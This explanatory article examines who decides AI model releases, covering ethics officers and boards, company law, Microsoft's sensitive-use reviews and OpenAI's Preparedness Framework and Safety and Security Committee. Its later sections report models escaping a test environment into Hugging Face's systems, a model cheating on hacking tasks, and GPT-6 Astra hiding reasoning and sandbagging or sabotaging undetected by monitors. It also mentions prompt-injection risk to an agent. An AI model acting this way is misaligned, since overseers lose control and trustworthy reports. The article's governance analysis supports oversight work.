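# Ethics Advisers in AI Organisations: Who Decides on Deployment and How Dissent Is Recorded

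## What is an ethics adviser, and what powers can one be given?

An ethics adviser is a person or group whose job is to advise an organisation on whether its conduct is ethically acceptable. Research bodies, industry associations and companies that develop AI have appointed such advisers. They advise on questions such as whether to deploy a system, either by releasing it to the public or by running it inside the organisation. Universities and hospitals have long had similar committees to review research on human subjects, but the practice has no standard form in AI. Analytics India Magazine reported that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, found an AI ethics board or committee in 65% of organisations with mature practices, though some companies had doubts about how effective these bodies were.

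The word "adviser" does not specify how much power a person has over a release. An adviser may be able to stop it, or may learn of it only when everybody else does.

### The roles, and one decision

An ethics officer is one named person whose job is to advise. An ethics board is a group, inside or outside the organisation, that advises or rules on ethical questions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) loosely defines such a board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior".

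An ethics board is different from the board of directors, which is legally responsible for governing the company. The directors appoint, and can remove, the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. They can also delegate a task such as safety oversight to a board committee made up of a few directors.

Under company law, ethics advisers' powers depend heavily on the position they hold. Many American companies are registered in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* sets the rules. The board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. A board committee consists only of directors and can exercise nearly all of the full board's powers. Officers have whatever titles and duties the bylaws or a board resolution give them. A "chief ethics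 officer" therefore has only the powers the company has written down for the role, and the directors can usually change them.

Suppose a company has trained a model that answers medical questions and wants to release it in March. Its testers find that the model occasionally recommends a dangerous dose. The ethics officer reads the results and recommends waiting until the engineers have fixed the fault. This recommendation is advisory, meaning that the decision-maker may lawfully reject it. The company's ethics board, which includes two doctors, votes to support the officer. Both opinions go to the chief executive, who is also considering a competitor's launch date and decides to release the model.

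In many companies the chief executive's decision would settle the matter. In this one, the chief executive has to report the decision to the directors' safety committee, which can hold back the release if the directors have delegated that power to it. The full board can overrule the chief executive.

The ethics officer and the ethics board have not made a decision at any stage. If the directors side with the chief executive, the release goes ahead even though both advisers oppose it. Unless a Delaware company's charter or bylaws require more, a majority of directors is a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), and a majority of those present can approve a decision. Three directors on a board of nine can therefore approve the release if only five attend.

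### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

A decision right is a formal power over a decision. An organisation can give its ethics adviser any of the following decision rights, listed from least to most demanding for the organisation.

1. To be informed. The company must tell the adviser about the release before it happens.
2. To be consulted. The company must ask for the adviser's opinion while the decision is still open.
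3. To receive a written answer. A chief executive who rejects the advice must explain why, in writing.
4. To delay. The adviser can hold the release for a set period, or until the company has run a further test.
5. To veto, subject to override. The adviser can stop the release, but a higher body can proceed anyway under conditions fixed in advance.
6. To give final approval. The release cannot happen without the adviser's consent, and nobody in the company can supply that consent instead.

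An adviser's rights to be informed, to be consulted and to receive a written answer all leave the chief executive free to release the medical model in March. They still have some value. A chief executive who must explain in writing why a known dosing fault is acceptable needs a reason that will hold up when it is read later, perhaps by the directors or a court.

The power to delay is the first that imposes a burden the company can't argue its way out of. The law firm CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018) listed this as a drawback, because approval steps lengthen the time to market, which matters in a fast-moving field. A company can defeat a delay by waiting, so the power's value depends on what has to happen before the delay ends. Schuett and colleagues treat it as the fallback for an ethics board that lacks a full veto.

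The strength of a veto that can be overridden depends mostly on the conditions for overriding it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority that the ethics board did. If that means the same share of votes, the veto is quite hard to override. Suppose the ethics board votes eight to two against the medical model. An override would need eight of nine directors, because seven is just short of 80%. Two directors who agreed with the ethics board could therefore keep the veto in place, and after a unanimous ethics board vote, one would be enough. If "the same majority" only means the same threshold, such as more than half, the directors can override the veto far more easily, so a charter that doesn't specify which meaning applies leaves it unclear who makes the final decision.

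An insurance company provides a working example of an override clause. An agreement gave its founders and other early owners the right to approve mergers, large share issues and new lines of business in advance. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement over this agreement. Under the revised agreement, the directors can act without the owners' approval if they reasonably determine that their legal duties require it. They must normally first give the owners notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting. The owners can then go to court over whether the determination was reasonable.

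An ethics board with a clause like Goosehead's, which was not written with AI in mind, would be in a much better position than one whose advice the chief executive can ignore without explanation. The directors would still make the final decision, but they would have to listen to the objection first and be ready to defend their reasoning afterwards.

### What directors can and cannot hand over

The main obstacle to giving an ethics officer final approval is that directors have their own legal duties. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a state guide, describes these as duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. A director who lets someone else decide has a hard time showing that they met the duty of care.

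British law is more explicit. Section 173 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006* (2006) requires directors to exercise independent judgment. According to the Act's official notes, directors may not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise, unless the company's constitution authorises it. The law firm RPC's *Oscars 2026* adds that directors can rely on advice provided they judge for themselves whether to follow it. The directors of a British AI company could therefore follow their ethics officer's advice every time, as long as they made up their minds each time, but they could not resolve to obey the officer in future unless the constitution allowed it.

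Section 173 provides two exceptions to this. Directors do not breach the duty when they act under an agreement that the company has duly entered into, even one that restricts their future discretion, or when they act in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

Delaware law has a similar result. A charter can assign the directors' powers to other people. Without such a provision, any authority that the company delegates to an officer remains subject to the directors' power to manage, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*. The Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on the opinions of officers, or of outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection gives directors some encouragement to listen to an ethics officer, but does not oblige them to follow the officer's advice.

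Contracts that limit directors' decisions have led to much litigation. Under the traditional test, which Laster traces to a 1956 case, courts consider whether an arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. In 2024 the Court of Chancery applied this test to an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, and struck down eighteen requirements for the founder's advance approval. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late. It did not decide whether the terms had broken the law, but held that they were at worst voidable, meaning effective until a court annuls them, because the company could have put the same terms in its charter.

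By then the legislature had changed the law. Since 2024 the Delaware Code has allowed a company to agree with its current or prospective stockholders that it will obtain the consent of named "persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. The wording does not confine the approving body to directors and stockholders, so an investor who cared about safety could apparently ask for a clause under which the company releases no model without its ethics board's consent. However, the Moelis and Goosehead disputes were both about founders keeping control of their companies, and a court might not treat an ethics board the same way. An ethics board that signs its own contract and owns no stock is outside this provision. It would have to rely on the company's general power to make contracts, and on a court treating the contract as ordinary outside business rather than a restraint on the directors.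 Owning stock can solve that problem, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares.

An outside ethics board can bind a company and an internal one hardly can, partly because a contract needs two parties. An outside board can be a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, that the company can contract with. An internal board is a group of employees with no legal existence apart from the company, so it can't be the other party to a contract. Management or the directors can also disband it whenever they like. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. There are two exceptions. The company can write the power into its charter, or it can give the decision to a committee of directors, in which case the adviser has to become a director or persuade the people who are.

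A contract might not stop a rich company from releasing a model, because the worst legal consequence that Schuett and colleagues foresee for breaking it is contractual liability, whose cost the company could afford. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media content, not the release of AI systems.

### Designing an ethics board

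Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: legal structure, responsibilities, membership, decision-making and resources. They draw on existing boards and on what is known about corporate governance. They do not measure whether any design has prevented harm, so their views on which option reduces risk are only informed judgments.

An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, or help assess the risks of a particular system. It could also review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Giving the board more responsibilities is not always better, because other teams may check a model less carefully if they know the board will check it too. That is dangerous when a part-time board only has time for a quick look.

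Members of an outside ethics board are freer to object than employees on an internal one, but they depend on what the company chooses to show them. Employees can learn things from informal conversations with colleagues, though they report to managers and have less protection if they argue for something unpopular.

Disputes over membership can end an ethics board before it starts work. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the people it had picked. Schuett and colleagues favour having a special formation committee choose the first members and the board choose their successors, because a company that keeps making the appointments can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and a member's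 substantive decisions should never count as such a reason.

Voting rules can determine whether an ethics board blocks a release. Suppose a board has ten members, seven attend, and five vote to block the medical model. The motion passes if the rules require a majority of the members present, which is four votes, but fails if they require a majority of all members, which is six. A high quorum has a similar effect, because a few absences can prevent any decision. If the board's main power is to object, the release then usually goes ahead. An ethics board also has to settle whether members may abstain or vote by proxy, who takes minutes and who can read them, and whether it can call an urgent meeting itself. If only the company can call one, the board may not meet until after the model is released.

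An ethics board also needs funding, but a company that pays it directly can use the money as leverage. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Information is harder to secure, because a company can withhold a test result, send it late or bury it in a long document, even unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to use several sources and check them against each other.

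They think an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work that other parts of a company already do, but is worth having as an extra layer of defence when the stakes are high. Most of its value depends on whether its members are willing and able to do the job.

### How much authority should a committee have?

IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Governance Framework*, which appears on the Indian government's AI portal, compares having no ethics committee, an advisory committee and a governance committee. A company with no committee saves money, but nobody in it has an organisation-wide picture of how responsibly it uses AI. An advisory committee leaves existing power structures in place, but it can become a "talking shop" that finds problems rather than solutions, because the duty to act stays with the executives. A governance committee has real authority, and IndiaAI credits it with assured enforcement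 and the least risk. However, it can become a barrier to adopting AI at all, and executives may refuse to sit on it without a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for decisions they make in good faith.

IndiaAI also lists two variants. A company can set up a separate committee for each AI system, which brings focus but adds cost and complexity. This suits large organisations whose divisions largely run themselves. Alternatively, it can set up a mediation committee, which concentrates on solving problems and builds expertise over time, though staff may need new skills and the organisation has to get used to an unfamiliar body.

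IndiaAI's advice on where each model fits is a little strange. It recommends the governance committee, the one that can enforce its decisions, for organisations whose AI projects carry low risk. But the power to stop a release seems most useful where a release could do the most harm. Perhaps the worry is that such a committee would block too much when projects are risky, but the framework states each recommendation in a few words, without cases or data, so it's hard to tell.

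Its recommendations for committee members are easier to accept. At least one member should come from outside the organisation and be free of its pressures and goals. Members should be protected when they object openly. The committee should be transparent about how it works, but members should be able to keep certain findings confidential for their own safety. An ethics officer who works alone and is paid by the company may need that protection even more.

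## What can an ethics officer change inside an AI company?

An ethics officer who can only advise may still change a system a good deal if the advice comes early and reaches someone who can act on it. If a company plans to release a medical model in March and the officer first sees it in February, the engineers have already trained it and the sales staff may have promised it to hospitals. The officer can ask for a warning label or a delay, but by then a delay looks expensive. An officer who saw the first proposal could have suggested that the model look up doses in a reference table instead of generating them. At that stage, the change would have needed little extra work, and no one would have had to overrule a colleague to make it.

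In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, Forrester analyst Brandon Purcell argues that the person responsible for AI ethics should join a project at the start, set its requirements, bring in the people it will affect and have a say in the final decision to go ahead. Helping to set the requirements strengthens an officer's later objection, because the officer can point to a requirement that the model fails.

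The reporting line determines who hears an objection first. Purcell thinks the role should be at vice-president level or above, and usually places it under whichever executive runs data and AI. That executive knows about new projects, but may also have promised the product. Gopinath Polavarapu, chief digital and AI officer at the software company Jaggaer, would have the officer report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board of directors. Access to the directors matters most when the chief executive favours the release, since directors can hold back a faulty model only if somebody tells them about the fault.

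There is more disagreement about whether the officer should also be able to pause work. Polavarapu thinks the officer should. Ryan Mangan, who founded the company EfficientEther, says that without a place among the top executives and "real veto power" the role is little more than a title. Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner would rather have the ethics officer chair an advisory board that cannot take control of a project. He argues that managers who fear losing control will stop bringing their dilemmas to the board. This is a serious drawback, because an officer with a veto could end up knowing less about the company's projects than one without. A company can reduce the problem by making it compulsory to notify the officer, as Microsoft does for some uses of AI.

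Buytendijk also says that he and his colleagues asked advisory boards how often managers don't follow their recommendations, and that this "essentially never happens". That isn't enough to conclude that advice is as effective as a veto.

Managers who choose to bring a dilemma to a board have already shown they are willing to listen, and a board that wants to keep its influence may avoid recommending anything they would refuse. Buytendijk does not say how many boards or recommendations there were. Most of the other people Computer Weekly quotes are also analysts, consultants and vendors, so their views rest on experience rather than measurement.

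Few companies have tried having a dedicated ethics officer. Four years after the World Economic Forum called for chief AI ethics officers, Computer Weekly found that the role had not become common outside large technology vendors. In a survey for the company Dastra, 51% of organisations regarded AI compliance as a job for the data protection officer, who oversees how a company handles personal data. Isabella Grandi of the IT services company NTT Data says that most companies add ethical oversight to somebody's existing job, where it has limited influence. Even a well-placed officer is unlikely to stop a company from following a broad trend, such as using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to do work that staff did before.

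### Chloé Bakalar at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly had one dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, until she left in July 2026. She had joined as AI ethics lead in August 2025 after six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and applied the company's ethical principles to products such as Facebook and Instagram. At OpenAI, she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. OpenAI did not announce her departure, which the Financial Times reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

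Several outlets then repeated the story but added little independent evidence. The Irish Times (2026) ran it under the same headline. Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, both credited the Financial Times. The claims that Bakalar was the only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement as of August come from one unnamed person familiar with her role, although OpenAI's published reply did not dispute them.

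Bakalar declined to comment, and the Financial Times did not report why she left, whom she answered to, whether she could pause a release, or whether OpenAI had ever rejected her advice. Her case is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treats ethical objections. It is better evidence that relying on one person is fragile, since the company lost its only specialist when she resigned and the public learned of it about a month later.

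OpenAI says that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" there, and that several research teams build ethical considerations into its models. Bakalar had similarly told a recent conference that ethics is "everyone's responsibility" and that no AI developer should have a single person as its moral centre. But her job was to lead the ethics work, so her remarks fit a company that has an ethics lead and expects everyone else to share the responsibility. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had no ethics lead after July.

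She left while OpenAI was moving other safety work closer to its researchers. Earlier in 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote its stated aim that advanced AI should benefit all humanity. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation that brought safety and research teams together. OpenAI said that safety work needed a more direct role in decisions on models, products and launches, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026). If safety staff get that role, they could gain influence even as they lose their separate teams.

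OpenAI also showed that it could slow down without an ethicist. In August, it said it would develop Astra, an unreleased model, more slowly while it strengthened its security controls. However, it's much harder to test whether a chatbot encourages unhealthy attachment, or whether a model might be conscious, than to test whether a model can break into computers and decide in advance what result should worry the company. Those harder questions were part of Bakalar's field, and they are probably the easiest to neglect when no one has the job of raising them.

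### Microsoft's internal review

Microsoft relies on an office and a set of compulsory procedures instead of one person. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, and an Office of Responsible AI that works with product teams. Above them is a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott lead the Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. Responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with the board committee that handles environmental, social and public policy.

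A product team has to notify the Office when its system counts as a "sensitive use". Three kinds of foreseeable use or misuse trigger this:

- a consequential effect on somebody's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that raises safety alerts in a factory;
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

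The criteria apply before anyone has proved that a system is harmful, so the Office doesn't have to wait for a worried manager to come forward. It still depends on teams to describe their products accurately. Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about each generative AI release and automatically assigns requirements from their answers, with quality checks on the results.

Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. That is almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

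A review at Microsoft changed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The sensitive-uses team and the red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, identified the risk that hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the agent. The product team made Cowork ask for the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. It also made Cowork refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

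Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, is closer to the medical model. The Office and the product team worried that users would leave out details that change the answer, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft then offered it only to selected adult users in the United States.

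In both cases the reviewers were involved while the design could still change. But Microsoft chose the examples, and it released both products. The company publishes the number of reviews but not how many ended in a refusal, a delay or no change, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers prevailed against a reluctant product team.

The Office's strongest power may come from writing rules before a dispute arises. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, Microsoft says the Office defines and periodically updates a list of "restricted uses". Before Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its staff must check the list, and they cannot proceed if the use is on it. A sensitive use goes to review, which determines whether the team must do more to manage the risk. Once an ethics officer gets a use onto the restricted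 list, they do not have to argue against it each time a team proposes it.

Similarly, Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires product teams to prevent human-like behaviour in chatbots and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. A policy like this stays in force after whoever argued for it resigns, although executives can still rewrite it.

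Microsoft's transparency report does not name who decides when reviewers and a product team disagree. Microsoft says that the Office gives guidance and that assessment teams check test results at release checkpoints. The line of management suggests that a serious dispute would go up to the vice-presidents on the Council, and perhaps to Smith and Scott. The Council meets quarterly and can hardly settle nine sensitive cases a week, so people lower down must resolve nearly all of them. Microsoft's most capable models also come under a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

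The role of Aether, Microsoft's committee on AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research, is also uncertain. ConductAtlas' *microsoft responsible ai principles*, an outside summary of Microsoft's responsible AI web page, lists the committee as part of the company's governance. The chain of oversight that Microsoft sets out in the 2026 report runs from the product groups through the Council to the directors and does not include Aether. The committee may still give expert advice, but nothing in that chain suggests that a release needs its approval.

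### A dedicated officer or a shared duty?

Microsoft's numbers are a good argument for sharing the work. No single officer could read 2,500 reviews a year carefully, and the engineers building a system will usually notice its faults first. Tom's Guide gives a related argument for OpenAI's reorganisation, that a safety team brought in at the end finds problems after the important design decisions have been made.

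A dedicated officer can also make other people less careful. Buytendijk warns that the rest of the organisation may come to think that making the right ethical decisions is the officer's job. Schuett and colleagues raise the same worry about ethics boards.

Sharing the duty does not supply the expertise, though. Purcell gives the example of a company that calls a hiring system fair because the most qualified candidate gets the job. The data used to judge who is qualified may be skewed, so somebody should compare acceptance rates across groups of applicants. He thinks a person trained in ethics would know to ask about this, while an ordinary data scientist might not. Lawyers and data protection officers have relevant skills, but Purcell doubts that data protection officers usually know enough about how AI models are built and evaluated.

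Independence is the harder problem. Tom's Guide points out that a separate safety team can push back against colleagues who are trying to make a model more capable. An engineer who shares responsibility for ethics also works to the team's launch date and may depend on its manager for promotion. That engineer might readily report a bug but hesitate to say the whole product should wait. If everyone is responsible, each person can also reasonably assume someone else has raised the objection.

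Microsoft combines the two arrangements, with a central office and "champions" inside product groups who help their colleagues apply its rules. This seems better than a lone ethicist or a shared duty that nobody is in charge of, because many people can look for problems while a few have the job of pursuing them. A small company that can afford only one officer, or a part-time one, would do better to give that person early access to every project and direct access to the directors than a grander title.

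## Who decides on a release at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether to release a model or appoints someone else to decide. A group of senior employees advises on the most serious risks beforehand, and a committee of directors can stop the release. The written procedure gives no role to a head of ethics, so Chloé Bakalar's departure did not change it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the roles of the employees and the chief executive. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. The directors' committee gets its strongest power from two agreements that OpenAI made in 2025 with the attorneys general (the chief legal officers) of Delaware and California.

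### From test results to a decision

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Before releasing a medical model, OpenAI would check under the framework whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. Other teams, following other rules, would handle the risk that it sometimes recommends a dangerous dose.

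Each capability has two thresholds. A model is High if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while developing a Critical model, even one it does not intend to release.

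On the way to release, a model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.
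3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk is left.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or the person he has designated, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
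6. The directors' Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in the procedure suggests. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI calls this person "Leadership". Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chair could therefore settle a disagreement alone, and an objection shared by most members might never become the group's advice.

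Leadership can also decide without the group, even though the group has a right to be consulted. OpenAI wrote that the group can't "filibuster", so it can't hold up a launch by failing to finish its review. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to say when leadership has rejected the group's advice.

The group makes the final decision on two narrower matters. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The coverage decision can matter a lot because a model outside the framework skips every later step.

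Some of the framework's wording leans towards release. The group must try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

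### Which version is in force?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework and included no new text. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still linked the framework's name to the page where the company had announced version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 therefore appears to be the latest published version, and the steps above come from it.

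OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on deployment. The document explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and it adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for European purposes.

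OpenAI has since described the procedure more loosely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that it may review its risk determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the directors' committee oversees them. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every covered release. The 2026 document is a general overview, though, and is probably not meant to replace the rules.

Changes to the framework go through the same people. The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules that apply to his own decisions, unless the directors intervene.

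According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on these risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but it dates from May 2026, before the July reorganisation, so it can't show whether the team survived. Dissolving the team could weaken the testing, because somebody else would have to do it. It would not change who decides on releases, since the framework gives the team no decision rights.

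### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose.)

The committee began with much less power. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September OpenAI made the committee independent, without Altman and with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. Jay Peters reported for The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release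 until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

In October 2025, OpenAI committed to Delaware and California that the committee would keep its power to halt a release. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from restructuring its business. After about a year of review, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding. Under these agreements, the committee can require safeguards for a model, including halting its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own rules for release.

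The committee can stop a release even if it agrees that the Safety Advisory Group followed every step of the Preparedness Framework and that the model met the standard. The framework's text has not been updated to reflect this. It mentions only the board's power to reverse a decision, and describes the committee as a body that reviews decisions and asks for reports.

The committee's remit is also wider than the framework's. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health. A medical model with a dosing fault would fall within that remit.

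Several other terms support the committee. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. The Foundation can appoint and remove those directors through a special class of shares. The attorneys general meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that could undermine their oversight. A state could sue if OpenAI ignored an order to halt a release, but it would find it much harder to challenge the committee's failure to give one.

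The framework does not require the committee's approval for a release, which goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. The committee's power therefore depends on hearing about problems in time. To help with this, the agreements let Kolter attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information that its directors receive. They also let the Foundation obtain information, resources and access to employees from the company. These are better rights than most outside ethics boards have. But the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff when OpenAI made the agreements, so it had to rely heavily on summaries by the people whose decisions it was reviewing. Those summaries could leave out unfavourable test results.

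Three of its four members were also directors of the company. Kolter, the exception, sits only on the Foundation's board and has no vote at the company, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman sat on both boards, so they would have had to halt a product as Foundation directors while governing the company that wanted to sell it. The duty to put the mission first reduces that conflict in theory.

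In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board of directors and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation says he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's own account is the better authority. He can vote in the committee to halt a model, but not on the company's business.

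According to a note at the foot of the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, so the recusal appears to cover his government work. If it applied to the committee, he could do almost none of the job the Foundation has just given him.

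Christiano's appointment appears to meet a requirement set by the attorneys general that the Foundation add a second director who is not on the company's board. More usefully, it gives the committee a second technical expert. Christiano has spent years studying when a model is too dangerous to use, so he is less likely to accept a summary that lacks detail.

### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's handling of it is the best available test of the framework. In the summer of 2026, two other OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

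The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. Version 2 does not specify them, and in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest training run until August 28, while smaller-scale training continued. Fortune (2026) linked the pause to the framework's commitment and reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in to harden its training systems, so it may have had both reasons.

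It is unclear whether a partial pause satisfied the rule. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards internally before it resumed the work, since the framework does not require it to publish them first. It could also argue that Astra did not count as Critical until the company confirmed the rating on September 1. The second argument is weaker, because OpenAI wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

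OpenAI also gave ordinary staff more power to stop work in progress. Under monitoring rules it announced in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A release, by contrast, goes ahead unless somebody senior objects. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

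On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later. The evidence for the safeguards was fairly strong in places. In tests that used tricks to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

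Other results were worse than before. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI relies on the same kind of monitoring as a second layer of protection. It said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

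A careful adviser could have supported or opposed the release, so it would be useful to know what the advisers recommended. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is the Safety Advisory Group's own test, which suggests that the group judged that Astra had met it. But neither announcement mentions the group, the chief executive's decision or the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI wrote "we believe" throughout. The public can examine much of the evidence but cannot tell whether anyone voted, or how.

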